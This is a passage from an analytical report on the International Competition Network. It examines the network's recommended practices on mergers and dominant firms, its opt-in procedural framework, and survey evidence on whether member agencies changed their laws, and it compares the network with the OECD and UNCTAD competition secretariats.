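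The recommended practices are less help with the twelfth authority, which insisted on the sale of a factory. Under the practice on remedies, authorities should correct the harm a merger is likely to cause, not use the review to make the market more competitive than it was before. The twelfth authority could accept that advice and still believe the sale was necessary. The practices can spare firms pointless reviews but cannot rule out conflicting decisions. Coppola and O'Brien credit the merger practices with prompting dozens of agencies to change their rules or methods.

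### What the outside advisors contribute

The ICN's non-governmental advisors (NGAs), who may come from business or consumer groups, are invited to take part after consultation with any member that may have an interest in the choice. Some represent an association, and others take part as individual experts. Under the ICN's rules, they may comment on work plans and draft texts but may not speak for the network. Members may also consult experts of their own choosing.

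About 50 advisors attended the first conference in Naples, alongside officials from 59 agencies. The conference's small discussion sessions were for officials only until 2004, when the ICN opened them to advisors. Advisors also moderate and speak at conference sessions. According to the ICN's agenda for Manila, Simon Roberts, an advisor listed under South Africa's competition authority, moderated the session on food and agriculture, and an advisor listed under the French authority was one of the speakers.

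Kraus and Coppola call the advisors' part in the merger subgroup "crucial", and the way the work was organised supports this view. A lawyer who has filed the same merger in twelve countries has seen twelve merger laws applied, while most officials apply only their own country's. The advisors contributed this experience and did much of the work, as the network has no staff of its own.

The advisors also had an interest in the result, because companies that buy other companies want fewer and simpler filings, and so do their lawyers. Kraus and Coppola describe the subgroup's advisors as leading practitioners and academics who represented major bar and business organisations, and they mention no consumer groups. Ronald Stern, the senior competition lawyer at General Electric, was an active participant. The subgroup's report on the cost of multiple filings relied on existing literature and anecdotes,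 so the agencies had no firm figure to check the advisors' complaints against.

The danger of business writing its own rules was nevertheless smaller here than it might seem, because the agencies had to agree to every practice and also stood to benefit. An authority that reads hundreds of harmless filings has less time for harmful mergers. The ICN's *Merger Working Group* (2025) plan for 2025–26 still lists cutting public and private costs among the group's aims. The text does not always favour speed either. For instance, it states that authorities need enough time to investigate complex mergers properly. Advisors' interests would deserve more suspicion where firms and authorities want different things, such as on how strictly to treat a dominant company.

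### When members disagree: dominant firms

Eleanor Fox, a law professor who served on ICPAC, called the ICN's early projects "low hanging fruit" (reported in John and Gray 2012). Most officials could see that pointless merger filings wasted time, but they agreed much less about dominant firms. One authority may see a low price or an exclusive contract as ordinary competition, while another sees it as an attempt to destroy a rival.

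In 2005, some participants objected to the first proposal for a working group on the subject, which they said was too difficult. The ICN created the group a year later. The group started by describing members' laws rather than recommending changes to them, and in 2007 it published a report comparing the aims of 33 national systems.

The working group then tried to write recommended practices on the narrower question of how an authority should decide whether a firm is dominant. The members soon deadlocked over whether an authority could presume dominance from a firm's market share. Suppose a cement company has held 70 per cent of its market for ten years, and new firms find it very hard to enter. A presumption would let the authority treat the company as dominant unless the company proved otherwise. Without one, the authority would have to examine all the relevant evidence itself, including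 whether new competitors might still enter and how easily customers could switch suppliers.

Officials from older authorities generally insisted on the full examination. Those from newer authorities wanted a shortcut because they had fewer people and less experience. But some officials in established agencies, including the American ones, thought a presumption of dominance reasonable when both the market share and the barriers to entry were high and lasting. The members also disagreed about "safe harbours", market shares below which a firm could assume it was not dominant. Two FTC officials who took part, Lagdameo and Heimert, later recalled that the group nearly abandoned the project.

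Under the text the members adopted in 2008, authorities should use market shares as "an indication or starting point". According to the comments, they should then consider other factors, such as possible entry and whether the firm has kept its share for a significant time. Each side could find part of its position in this wording. John and Gray observe that the practices are general enough to fit a range of approaches in actual cases, and are at least as useful for teaching as for legal guidance. For example, a cement company with a 70 per cent share could not learn from them whether it was dominant.

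If a group cannot agree, the rules allow it to set out the competing views. It can also choose a type of document that needs less agreement. The group on dominant firms has put its advice on particular kinds of conduct into a workbook for investigators, which can describe several methods without ranking them. When the cartel group began work in 2004, its members condemned cartels but had very different laws, so it compiled a manual of investigative techniques instead of writing recommended practices.

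Although a permanent secretariat could have drafted compromises on dominance, and perhaps found one sooner, it could not have given the newer authorities more economists or made the older ones accept a presumption. The recommended practices on mergers are more precise than those on dominance mainly because the members had less to disagree about.

### A framework that agencies join by name

When the ICN adopts a recommended practice, no individual agency says it will follow the practice. A company under investigation may know that the network recommends a fair hearing, but not whether the authority investigating it accepts that recommendation. The ICN's Framework on Competition Agency Procedures partly fills this gap by asking agencies to sign up to it.

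The idea began with a US Department of Justice project on fair procedure, The Global Legal Post reported. The ICN already had recommendations on fairness in merger reviews from 2003 and 2004, and was finishing a broader set on investigations. The Steering Group approved the framework on 3 April 2019 (ICN, 2019), and the network launched it on 15 May at its annual conference in Cartagena, Colombia. More than 60 agencies had joined by the time Australia's authority announced its own participation (ACCC, *International competition regulators sign new competition framework*). Some were not ICN members, since the framework is open to any competition agency. The framework followed two earlier opt-in schemes for cooperation in merger and cartel cases.

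*ICN's Framework for Competition Agency Procedures, Part 1* (O'Brien, 2019) divides the framework into a list of basic principles and a set of tools for putting them into practice. Under the principles, an authority should treat foreign firms no worse than domestic ones, tell a firm what it is accused of, let it see the evidence it needs for its defence, respect its right to a lawyer and give reasons for its decision in writing. An independent court or tribunal must be able to review a contested penalty. For authorities that want to go further, the framework refers to the ICN's recommended practices on investigations, which the members adopted in the same year.

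An agency joins by sending a form to the framework's three co-chairs, currently the German and Polish agencies and the US Department of Justice. It declares that it intends in good faith to follow the principles as far as its national law allows. If its law prevents it from applying one of them, it can say so and join anyway. Within six months it must complete a form that describes its procedures and explains any such exceptions, and the co-chairs publish the form on the ICN's website. An agency may leave at any time by giving written notice.

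Each participant can also ask another for a "dialogue" about its procedures. For example, if a foreign authority investigating a Chilean shipping company refuses to show the company the evidence, Chile's authority can ask to discuss the refusal, provided both authorities belong to the framework. The foreign authority must respond in good faith, but it decides for itself whether to change anything. The company has no right to demand a dialogue, and the talks stay confidential unless both authorities agree otherwise. This is the nearest the ICN has come to the mediation of disputes that ICPAC once proposed, but the framework provides no mediator.

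The framework is also non-binding. Under the ICN text, it creates no legal rights or obligations for participants or the firms they investigate. Unlike a recommended practice, it includes a public statement from each agency, which lawyers and other authorities can compare with the agency's conduct, and a recognised way to raise a complaint. Participants must also meet at least every four years to review how the framework is working, although no report may identify an agency without its consent.

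Outsiders can't easily tell how much difference this makes. As the FTC's *ICN's Framework for Competition* points out, a small number of dialogues could mean agencies behave well, or that they are reluctant to challenge one another. The published forms are easier to check. In a 2021 report, the ICN said several agencies' forms described procedures that went beyond the framework's basic principles. But agencies write their own forms, and agencies with the worst procedures are probably the least likely to join.

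### The range of ICN work

Recommended practices are a small part of what the ICN issues. Coppola and colleagues sort its written work into recommended practices, practical guides and comparative reports, with reports making up the majority. They also describe other tools, for a total of six main types.

| Type of work | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended practices | Set a standard for all members | Merger notification |
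| Manuals and practical guides | Help investigators choose methods that have worked elsewhere | The anti-cartel enforcement manual |
| Comparative reports | Describe how members' laws and methods differ | Merger filing fees |
| Self-assessment tools | Let an agency compare its own rules with ICN advice | Merger review |
| Training videos | Teach officials the basics of their work | The "Training on Demand" series |
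| Frameworks that agencies join | Let willing agencies accept further commitments | Agency procedures |

Coppola and colleagues count about 20 to 25 topics a year across the working groups, though many lead to an online seminar or workshop rather than a new text. A typical group plans two or three written projects, some of which revise earlier work. The texts for 2025 included a new edition of the cartel manual's chapter on raids, a survey of how agencies measure their own effectiveness and a report on competition in farming and food markets.

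The ICN reports that revision continued in 2025–26, when the merger group updated its recommended practices on market definition and on "exiting firms", companies that would leave the market if the merger did not go ahead. The group also discussed how merger reviews fit with the checks that many governments make on foreign investment. The food markets project produced practical tools for agencies. The group on dominant firms, which had struggled with its first recommended practices, produced the year's most novel text, guidance on interim measures. The ICN links this guidance to a growing need for quick intervention in fast-moving markets.

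## Have competition authorities changed their laws and practice because of the ICN?

By 2022 the ICN's catalogue held more than 150 texts and tools, but publishing a text doesn't prove that it has any effect. Members may adopt a recommended practice that few of their officials know about. Officials who know about it may never use it, or may use it in a reform that their country would have made anyway, in which case the ICN didn't cause the change.

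A country can use an ICN text to justify changing a law that it would have changed anyway. Suppose the country in the ventilator case that made firms file within a week of signing now plans to abolish that deadline. Its authority voted for the ICN text on timing, its merger officials read it, and the ministry quoted it in the bill. But the ministry may already have decided to abolish the deadline because companies complained, and quoted the text because it was a convenient argument.

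In 2011 Hollman and Kovacic wrote that more countries' systems had come to reflect the ICN's recommendations, but that the full extent of adherence "remains unclear". Later surveys give a better idea of how many merger laws match the recommended practices and how many agencies use ICN work, but they provide much less evidence on whether the ICN caused laws or practice to change.

### What members say they have changed

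The broadest evidence on whether agencies use the ICN's work comes from the survey for its 2022 review. O'Brien (2021), who co-chaired the review, writes in *The ICN* that the German and Dutch authorities and the US FTC led it. They sent one questionnaire to members and another to outside advisors, and held discussion calls. Of the agencies that replied, 96 per cent said they used ICN work, and 95 per cent said they circulated it internally, most often to the staff who handle cases.

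The ICN also asked what kinds of change its work had inspired. Agencies could give more than one answer.

| Change inspired by ICN work | Share of responding agencies | Number of agencies, if 73 replied |
|---|---|---|
| Internal practices | 54.8% | 40 |
| Training | 54.8% | 40 |
| Agency guidance | 42.5% | 31 |
| Rules or legislation on process | 31.5% | 23 |
| Rules or legislation on substance | 21.9% | 16 |
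| No changes | 20.5% | 15 |

The numbers in the last column are inferred, because the review gives only percentages. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of agencies if 73 replied, which is about half of the 142 members at the time.

On that basis, 58 agencies reported at least one change. They make up 79 per cent of those that replied but only 41 per cent of all members, so the true share for the network could be much lower than 79 per cent. Fewer agencies reported a change to formal rules. The number is between 23 and 39, or 16 to 27 per cent of all members, depending on how many ticked both boxes.

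The agencies that did not reply to the survey had probably changed less. Half of those that replied said they took part in all five working groups, which suggests that the most active members were the most likely to answer. The response was still good by the network's standards. O'Brien notes that between 25 and 56 agencies answered each of the surveys behind six other ICN reports in 2020 and 2021.

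The answers were also self-reported. In most responding agencies, a dedicated unit or official coordinates work with the ICN. These people probably filled in the questionnaire, and they have some reason to think that the work is useful. The word "inspired" is also broad. An agency that rewrote its guidelines after studying five foreign examples and one ICN text could truthfully say that the ICN had inspired the change. O'Brien, who knew the preliminary results, called the evidence for a significant impact "anecdotal".

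Training is easier to check. The ICN's online library has more than 30 training videos, and 58 per cent of responding agencies said they had made them part of their staff training. The view counts, which are not self-reported, show that ten videos had more than a thousand views each and the top two had more than ten thousand, while about 20 had a thousand or fewer. The leading videos evidently have a real audience, though some viewers were surely students and private lawyers.

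The most common changes were the easiest to make. The head of an agency can usually change its training or internal procedures without asking anyone else, but a new filing threshold often needs an act of parliament. In a 2016 ICN survey on merger procedure, the reasons members gave most often for not following the network's advice were the cost and difficulty of changing legislation and winning outside support.

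### How closely do merger laws match the recommended practices?

Merger procedure offers better evidence, because one can compare a country's law with the ICN's text. The ICN surveyed 57 members in 2007, a small project group reviewed the laws of the 87 members that had merger control in 2011, and a 2016 ICN survey received answers from 80 of 100 jurisdictions. Anderson and Culliford (2021) bring the three together in *Surveying the Surveys*. Both had helped revise the ICN's text, so they had an interest in its success, but they also report its failures.

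| Does the country's system follow this advice? | 2007 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a substantial local connection before firms must file | 69% | 91% |
| Count the activities of the business being bought, not the seller's | 41% | 71% |
| Use measurable thresholds, such as sales or assets | 66% | 70% |
| Let firms file before they have a binding agreement | 57% | 81% |
| Set no filing deadline where firms must wait for clearance | 59% | 81% |
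| Allow discussions before filing | 70% | 86% |

A change in who answered may explain some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. In 2007, about 32 of the 57 members let firms file before they had a binding agreement. Suppose all 57 answered again in 2016 and none had changed its rules. Even if all 23 new respondents allowed early filing, the total would have been about 55 out of 80, or 69 per cent. The reported figure was 81 per cent, so on these assumptions about ten countries must have changed their rules. The small rise in the use of measurable thresholds, by contrast, could easily be due to the different respondents.

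In the 2016 questionnaire, 91 per cent of respondents said they required a local connection, but that figure is too high by the survey's own definition. Under both the questionnaire and the practices, the buyer's local activities alone were not enough, yet 38 per cent of respondents said elsewhere that these alone could trigger a filing. At least 29 per cent must therefore have given conflicting answers, and no more than 62 per cent can have met the definition. The mistakes may have been innocent, but they show the risk of relying on agencies to assess themselves.

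No respondent to the 2016 survey followed all the practices it covered, and jurisdictions' scores ranged from 34 to 95 per cent. More than 80 per cent of jurisdictions had no special procedure for companies in financial distress, which may not survive a long review. In 39 per cent, firms could not withhold documents covered by legal privilege or a similar protection.

The 2011 review is more useful for tracing change, because it separated laws that had always matched the practices from those that countries had reformed. Yoshizawa, in *How does the ICN accommodate its increasing diversity?*, reports the counts from Coppola's 2011 article. Of the 87 members, 44 followed the practice on review periods, 27 of them after reforming their rules to do so. On thresholds, 39 members followed the practice, 18 of them after a reform. The other 21 had compatible rules from the beginning, so the ICN did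 not change them.

These totals depend heavily on what counts as following the advice. The same 2011 research found that about 91 per cent of members had review periods with a clear end, but it could confirm only 31 per cent as clearing harmless mergers after a short first review. Both measures are part of the practice on review periods.

Evenett and Hijzen (2006), economists outside the ICN, tried to explain in *Conformity with International Recommendations on Merger Reviews* why some countries followed the practices more closely than others. They used a survey that private lawyers had conducted in early 2004 for a group of companies including General Electric and Goldman Sachs. The lawyers wrote to the 74 agencies then in the ICN and to one lawyer or academic in each jurisdiction. By the deadline, 33 agencies and 43 of these outside experts had sent substantially complete answers.

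The published results covered 56 jurisdictions and four recommended practices. The lawyers scored each answer as zero for no implementation, a half for partial implementation and one for full implementation, which gave Evenett and Hijzen 1,279 usable scores. They also found that rich countries and founding members were no more likely to respond than others. The only factor that made a difference was whether the country had a merger law, so this sample was probably more representative than the one in the 2022 review.

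Evenett and Hijzen tested twelve possible explanations and found that economic and political factors seemed to matter more than legal and institutional ones. They also found that the pattern differed markedly between the ICN's founders and other members. They concluded that this affects how fast and how far merger laws are likely to converge. Recommended practices can guide how a country writes its law, but they do little to change its economic and political conditions.

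Their study cannot measure the effect of the ICN's advice. The survey took place within about 18 months of members adopting the four practices, which is too soon for most countries to have passed new laws, so most of the agreement it found must have existed before then. One of their twelve hypotheses was that the countries that drafted the practices would follow them more closely, perhaps because officials tend to agree on rules their countries already apply.

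### Would the laws have changed anyway?

The most direct evidence comes from countries that said they had used an ICN text. Yoshizawa takes several examples from the ICN's 2012 statement of achievements. Finland's authority used the ICN's merger practices when the country reformed its filing thresholds, and cited them to promote legislative change. Colombia and Costa Rica relied on the practice on review periods to design reforms to their procedures. When China, which was not an ICN member, circulated a draft competition law, many foreign agencies and bar associations urged it to follow the merger practices, and later drafts reflected many of their comments.

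Yoshizawa goes too far in thinking that, because countries voluntarily credited the ICN with the changes it lists, there is no doubt that its work caused them. An agency that wants a reform has good reason to tell parliament that the reform meets an international standard, whether or not the standard gave it the idea. The examples do support part of von Finckenstein's argument that ICN standards give governments a defence against critics at home. Agencies have used the standards in this way, and if this helps a bill pass, the standards have had an effect even if the idea for the bill came from elsewhere.

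His claim that governments must be ready to explain any departure from the standards has less support. Germany's authority once cited the merger practices to show that a proposed reform met international standards. Later, Germany and Austria introduced thresholds based on the price of a deal. Anderson and Culliford say this arguably moved them away from the ICN's advice, because parts of the test are subjective. Their joint guidance on the test runs to more than 30 pages. When it came out in 2018, Mundt, the German authority's head, was chairing the ICN and urging members to put its work into practice.

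Other influences, such as joining the European Union, could account for many of the reforms that brought laws closer to the ICN practices. Ten countries, including the Czech Republic, joined in 2004 after bringing their laws into line with EU rules. The Czech Republic's use of the ICN practices on thresholds therefore does not show that the ICN was the main reason for its reform. But EU accession cannot explain the reforms in Finland or Sweden, which had been members since 1995, or those in Colombia and Costa Rica.

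Trade negotiations can also change competition law. In talks that ended in 1990, Japan agreed to strengthen its competition authority under pressure from the United States. But such pressure, like the World Bank's credit conditions, is more likely to determine whether a country has and enforces a competition law than details such as whether firms can notify a merger before they sign a contract. The more technical the change, the more plausible it is that a technical text contributed to it.

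The ICN's influence is harder to separate from that of the OECD, which helped draft the merger practices and issued its own recommendation on merger review in 2005. In a report that year on how to put its practices into effect, the ICN advised reformers to use the OECD's work as well, and to compare their laws with those of regional leaders and trading partners (ICN, 2005). A country that followed this advice would have had several models, and its officials might not know which had mattered most.

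Technical assistance also makes it hard to isolate the ICN's influence. Evenett and Hijzen suggest that some agencies with weak merger rules may join the ICN to show potential donors that they are serious about reform. If a foreign adviser then draws on the ICN text to help such an agency draft a new law, both the adviser and the ICN have contributed. But the adviser might have recommended much the same rules without the text, since officials who give advice abroad often come from the agencies that wrote the ICN's practices.

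The most serious rival explanation is that countries copy the United States and the European Union. Hollman and Kovacic expect good reforms to spread through this kind of imitation. American and European officials helped draft the ICN's merger practices, so a country that copied their laws could match much of the ICN's text even if nobody there had read it.

The spread of merger control began before the ICN existed. According to Coppola, the number of merger regimes rose from fewer than a dozen in 1990 to about 60 in 2000, and to more than 90 by 2011. Roughly two-thirds of the regimes in place in 2011 were older than the network, so the people who drafted them could not have used its advice, though later reformers could.

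The 2016 survey gives the best indication of what those reformers took from the ICN. Of the jurisdictions that replied, 65 per cent had used the merger practices when reviewing their own systems. Many used them to find weaknesses, some to draft particular rules or whole new merger regimes, and others to win support for change. In an earlier ICN survey, which Yoshizawa reports, 35 of 54 agencies said they had already changed their merger rules on the basis of the merger group's work. With the examples from individual countries, these answers make it likely that the ICN affected the content of many reforms and helped some of them pass. They are weaker evidence that it prompted countries to reform.

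### Why is the evidence so thin?

The ICN does not police compliance and has no inspectors or penalties. Evenett and Hijzen found that many competition officials disliked even the word "compliance" and preferred "conformity". Some may have feared that a poor rating would give private lawyers a reason to press them for changes.

Members are also lukewarm about less intrusive forms of monitoring. In the 2022 review, only 34.7 per cent of responding agencies supported reports on how specific members used ICN work, and 31.9 per cent supported reports on overall use. More agencies wanted the ICN to promote success stories (72 per cent) and supported outreach to agencies (81 per cent). Among outside advisors, 56 per cent supported reports on overall use, but only 16 per cent wanted reports on specific members. Private lawyers may be reluctant to criticise an authority that will decide their clients'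 next case.

Some of the early research covered only jurisdictions that had followed the ICN's advice or proposed to do so. *Implementation of the Recommended Practices for Merger Notification and Review Procedures* (Coppola, 2005), for example, describes interviews with 27 jurisdictions that had made or proposed changes in line with the practices. Such interviews can explain how reformers overcame opposition. Showing how often the advice works, or how much the text mattered, would also require interviews with countries that read it and left their laws alone.

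In 2011 the ICN issued a questionnaire that could have produced better evidence, because it let members compare their merger procedures with the recommended practices. Schlossberg, a private practitioner, called it a good step in *The International Competition Network Merger Working Group* (2013) but said more was needed. The questionnaire later supplied most of the questions for the 2016 survey. By 2021 nobody had updated it, and it no longer worked on the ICN's website. Anderson and Culliford urged the network to restore it and repeat the survey every three to five years.

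Even regular surveys could not fully establish whether the ICN caused the changes. Nearly every competition authority now belongs to the network, which leaves few similar countries outside it to compare with members. Researchers could instead compare laws before and after the ICN adopted a text, and check whether countries changed the rules it covered more often than other rules. They would need dated records of each country's law, including reforms that moved away from the ICN's advice.

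Most of the existing evidence also concerns mergers, the subject on which members found it easiest to agree. Yoshizawa found little comprehensive data on whether countries had followed ICN recommendations in other fields. A researcher can check whether a merger law sets a filing deadline, but it is much harder to check whether an authority treats market share as only a "starting point" when it decides whether a firm is dominant. That requires studying how officials reason from one case to the next.

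## What can competition bodies with a permanent secretariat do that the ICN cannot?

Learning how an authority reasons about its cases takes weeks of reading its decisions and interviewing its officials. The OECD and UNCTAD pay people to do this work, but the ICN has no employees who could do it. The OECD set up its competition committee in 1961. UNCTAD drafted principles on restrictive business practices, which the United Nations adopted in 1980, and it brings competition experts together every year. Hollman and Kovacic compared the two bodies with the ICN in 2011, and the table builds on their comparison.

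| | ICN | OECD Competition Committee | UNCTAD competition programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Agencies (142 in 2022) | Governments, mostly of richer countries (34 in 2011, a few more since) | Governments at any level of development |
| Staff | None of its own | A full-time secretariat in Paris | About ten professionals in Geneva (2011) |
| Money | Voluntary contributions; hosts pay for events | Contributions from member governments | United Nations funds |
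| Regular meetings | Annual conference, workshops, calls | Three a year in Paris (2011) | One a year in Geneva, plus a review conference every five years |
| Main output | Recommended practices, manuals, training | Research papers, country reviews, recommendations, data | Technical assistance, country reviews, principles |

In 2011 the OECD had about 2,500 staff and a budget of about €350 million to support about 250 committees, expert groups and working groups. An even split would have given each of them ten people and €1.4 million, or 30 people and about €4 million for the Competition Committee and its two working parties together. The actual split was certainly uneven, so these figures give only a rough idea of scale, but 30 people is close to the upper estimate of 33 full-time posts for the ICN's own coordinating work.

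Not all of these staff are permanent. In 2011 some of the OECD's competition staff had something like civil-service tenure, while others had contracts of six months to three years. Member governments lent and paid for a few more. At UNCTAD only a few of the ten or so professionals had full-time UN appointments. The others worked on renewable contracts of six months or less, which made it harder to recruit and keep good people.

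The OECD issued a recommendation on cartels in 1998, before the ICN existed. When the ICN asked its members for its 2022 review which subjects needed new recommended practices, cartels came first. The OECD does have a reputation for being slow, and its recommendation on merger review came three years after the ICN's first practices on the subject.

### Research and technical assistance

OECD staff prepare background papers for most sessions of the committee and its working parties. Members told Hollman and Kovacic that they valued these papers, and many agencies active in all three bodies called the OECD the best place for detailed policy debate.

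The members do much of the writing at the OECD too. In June 2005 the committee discussed how to evaluate competition authorities' work and resources. *Evaluation of the Actions and Resources of Competition Authorities* contains an analytical note by the OECD, written submissions from twelve countries and the European Commission, and a record of the discussion. The staff analysed the subject as a whole and kept the papers together.

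The ICN can also produce research. Its working group on agency effectiveness surveyed members between January and May 2024 on how they had measured their own performance over the previous five years, and published the results in March 2025 (ICN, 2025). The group had published a related report on strategic planning the year before. Officials with other jobs can evidently keep a research project going for several years. But when agencies named the kinds of ICN work they found most useful in the 2022 review, they mentioned recommended practices and guidance 29 times and reports only 11 times. Investigators may have less use for comparative reports than for guidance, whoever writes them.

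Technical assistance (helping a country write a competition law or train its officials) is harder to provide with borrowed staff. It was the main job of UNCTAD's competition secretariat in 2011, and its staff had unusually broad practical knowledge of such projects. UNCTAD also reached low-income countries that took no part in OECD or ICN events. The ICN has training videos and a scheme for pairing agencies, and its Steering Group has written letters of advice to members planning reforms. These mostly help countries that already have an agency and someone free to deal with the ICN. Many new agencies can spare only one or two people for all their international work, and the OECD and UNCTAD are better able than the ICN to pay for their travel.

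The OECD shares the cost of its training. It runs regional competition centres in Hungary and South Korea, where the national competition authorities paid more than 90 per cent of the costs in 2011. The OECD contributed its name and expertise.

### How an OECD peer review works

A peer review examines one country's competition law and how well its authority applies it. The ICN has no equivalent. Suppose the twelfth authority in the ventilator case wants to know why its merger reviews take so long. Its government asks the OECD for a peer review, and the Competition Committee hires an expert. According to Hollman and Kovacic, the expert reads the country's statutes, guidelines and decisions, then interviews the authority's officials and people outside it, such as private lawyers, academics, consumer groups and other parts of government.

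The expert writes a detailed report and presents it at a committee meeting. Delegates from other countries question the authority's officials, who have not seen the questions in advance. Hollman and Kovacic think "peer review" is partly a misnomer, because the expert or the OECD's staff have often scripted the questions and other authorities do no study of their own. The OECD now describes two stages. Its Secretariat first writes a report, and the committee or the Global Forum on Competition, which also includes non-members, then holds a review based on that report. Lead examiners take part in the review.

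The published report is milder than the expert's findings. If the authority's managers are inept or the country's courts are corrupt, the report "will not quite say so", according to Hollman and Kovacic, drawing on Kovacic's experience of these reviews. Countries volunteer for review, and few would do so if they expected public humiliation. Newer authorities tend to be more open to frank criticism than older ones, which are more likely to see a review as a threat.

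Even so, the authority under review learns more than the public does, because the expert usually gives it a frank spoken briefing and preparing for the review makes officials examine their own work. The twelfth authority might hear in private that its director insists on approving every letter, and read in the published report that it should delegate more decisions. The published recommendation would still help a reformer inside the authority or the ministry. The OECD, assessing its own influence, claims that its reports quickly become part of national debate.

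Paid staff also make it easier to review the same country again, so a later examiner can check what happened to the earlier recommendations. The OECD reviewed Brazil's competition policy in 2005, 2010 and 2019, and in 2020 it published a second review of El Salvador. Otieno (2026), in *OECD Competition Law Review*, reported in March that the OECD had recently released a review of Kenya.

The OECD has more influence over a country that is applying to join. Before Costa Rica joined, OECD reviewers assessed whether it was willing and able to implement the organisation's legal instruments on competition. The ICN admits any competition authority, so even with a larger staff it could not make reform a condition of entry.

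UNCTAD runs similar voluntary reviews. Its secretariat presented a revised procedure to a working group in 2022. According to the minutes, one proposed criterion for choosing a country was whether it could carry out the recommendations and any UNCTAD technical project that followed. UNCTAD can therefore identify a weakness and then help to fix it.

In the ICN's 2022 survey, several agencies suggested voluntary peer reviews, and 56 per cent of those that replied supported reviews or written advice for individual members. If the ICN borrowed examiners from its members, an official who criticised another authority might need its help on a cartel case the following month, and the examiner's own agency would have to pay for weeks of work that mainly benefited someone else. An expert hired by the OECD has fewer such worries, though OECD reports are still mild in their criticism. Hollman and Kovacic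 proposed instead to put pressure on countries by grouping or ranking them according to the standards they had adopted and put into effect. ICN members have shown little interest even in reports on which of them use its work.

### Keeping texts and records up to date

The lack of permanent staff shows most clearly in the ICN's compilations, which collect information from many agencies in a standard form. About three-quarters of the agencies that replied in 2022 had used the forms on mergers and on cartels, and two-thirds had used those on agency procedures. Ninety per cent wanted the ICN to continue this work. Their most common suggestion was to update the existing compilations, and the ICN warned its working groups to consider whether they had the capacity for updates before starting or keeping a compilation.

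If all 142 members had filled in these three forms, and each form needed a correction once every five years, about 85 forms would need correcting each year. The agencies would have to notice the change and send a new form, and the co-chairs of a working group, who serve for only three years, would have to chase agencies that forgot.

The OECD also depends on authorities to answer its questions, but its staff can ask the same ones every year. They publish a regular series on competition trends, which covers authorities' average budgets and staff numbers from 2015 to 2023. They also follow up on older recommendations. In 2016 the OECD reported on how countries had carried out its recommendation on bid rigging, and in 2022 it did the same for its recommendation on cooperation between authorities. In 2019 it reviewed its 1998 recommendation on cartels.

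The ICN relies on its website for its history and calls it the central repository for the network's institutional knowledge. Members said in 2022 that they could easily find current texts, but that the record of past events and of why the ICN had taken on particular work had gaps. They asked for an archive of workshop and webinar materials. They also wanted lists of former co-chairs, old work plans, conference hosts and their planning tips, and past interpretations of the Operational Framework.

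Some of this material may survive in the files of agencies that once held the posts, but a new official would have to know whom to ask. The lack of a record of past interpretations could matter because the rules leave much to judgement. If a chair once decided that two objections did not prevent consensus, a later chair might decide the opposite without knowing about the precedent. The ICN recommended setting aside resources for a major review of the website before 2026.

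Paid staff do not guarantee a good archive either. Hollman and Kovacic thought the OECD and UNCTAD made too little use of what they already knew, because staff were always preparing for the next meeting or report. Much of the knowledge was unwritten, and UNCTAD could lose it when a staff member's short contract ended. The OECD's competition committee published many of its papers outside the organisation's main online library. This was faster, but the OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Competition Committee* (2024) warned of difficulties in moving them to a new website. Some of the committee's legal instruments were also little known or little used.

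### What a secretariat costs

The same evaluation gave the committee's effectiveness and the quality of its products the top rating, "very high". It found strong evidence that the committee's work had prompted or speeded up changes in law and policy, which is more than the ICN has been able to show for its own work. However, the methods differed, since the OECD's evaluators used country case studies while the ICN sent its members a questionnaire. According to the OECD's *Evaluation and internal audit*, the unit responsible for these evaluations is part of its General Secretariat, so it is separate from the committee but not from the OECD.

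The evaluators rated the committee's functioning as only "satisfactory". They thought its bureau, the group of delegates that steers it, had grown too large to give quick advice, and that other delegates might have too little say in planning the work. They also noted that the chair had served unusually long by OECD standards. The lack of permanent staff may therefore not be the only reason the ICN kept its own chair for twelve years.

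Employing staff does not directly cause these faults or determine how long governments take to agree on an OECD recommendation. There is better evidence that a secretariat can develop an agenda of its own. Around 2010 the OECD's central staff were promoting "green growth", a project on how economies could grow with less damage to the environment, and pressed the organisation's committees to contribute. The Competition Committee spent part of its October 2010 meeting on the subject. Hollman and Kovacic worried that more projects like this would draw the committee away from its members' main work until they began to lose interest.

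By 2024 this had not happened. The evaluators instead complained that the committee worked too little with the rest of the OECD. Their unit belongs to the central organisation, which had wanted the committees to work together in 2010, so the pressure had not gone away. But the committee had evidently been able to resist much of it. The subject was also closer to competition policy than it may have seemed. In the 2022 survey, environmental sustainability was among the topics that ICN members most often asked their network to cover.

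Government control is a drawback that comes more from the OECD's membership than from its staff. Someone from a country's embassy to the OECD may sit in on meetings on sensitive subjects. Most of the committee's delegates head independent competition authorities, which probably limits interference. At UNCTAD, by contrast, competition meetings have tended to attract resident diplomats who know little about competition law, according to two authors whom Hollman and Kovacic cite.

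### Does the ICN depend on its rivals' staff?

Kovacic recalls that at a meeting in October 2001 senior figures in the OECD's competition committee and its secretariat feared that the ICN would draw members' attention away from them. Some officials at the OECD and UNCTAD urged agencies to stay out of the network. Both organisations then began to work faster and pay more attention to what their members wanted, and by 2011 the rivalry had eased.

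By then the ICN's Steering Group was also meeting in person outside the annual conference, alongside the OECD committee's sessions in Paris in February, June and October. Many agency heads were going to Paris anyway, so the ICN could bring its leaders together without paying for a venue or extra flights, but the arrangement tied it to the OECD's calendar. *Competition Committee*, an undated page from the Russian competition authority, FAS Russia, lists two OECD sessions a year. If that is right, the Steering Group has one fewer occasion to meet this way.

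The ICN has also relied on OECD staff for some of its written work. They helped draft the merger practices and had a larger role in the *OECD/ICN Report on International Co-operation in Competition Enforcement* (2021), which drew on a joint survey of authorities. Isolde Lueckenhausen led the drafting with a team of OECD colleagues. She was an official on loan to the OECD from the Australian competition authority, which is an ICN member.

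Hollman and Kovacic wanted to make this kind of cooperation routine. They argued that the OECD was best at producing research, while the ICN and UNCTAD could distribute it to more countries. They proposed that the OECD and UNCTAD supply detailed knowledge of what individual countries had tried, which the ICN could not easily gather, and that all three bodies use it in setting standards. For example, if OECD reviewers found the same cause of slow merger reviews in six countries, an ICN working group could use their findings to revise its recommended practice on review periods, and UNCTAD could help a seventh country apply the new text.

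The ICN can do some of its work without the OECD and UNCTAD. Its members wrote the recommended practices on dominance and the guidance on interim measures, and they run the workshops and the training library. They could probably continue all of this without the OECD, but they would need another source of detailed research and country reviews. The ICN's costs are therefore low partly because its members use the work of the OECD and UNCTAD secretariats, which governments already pay for.

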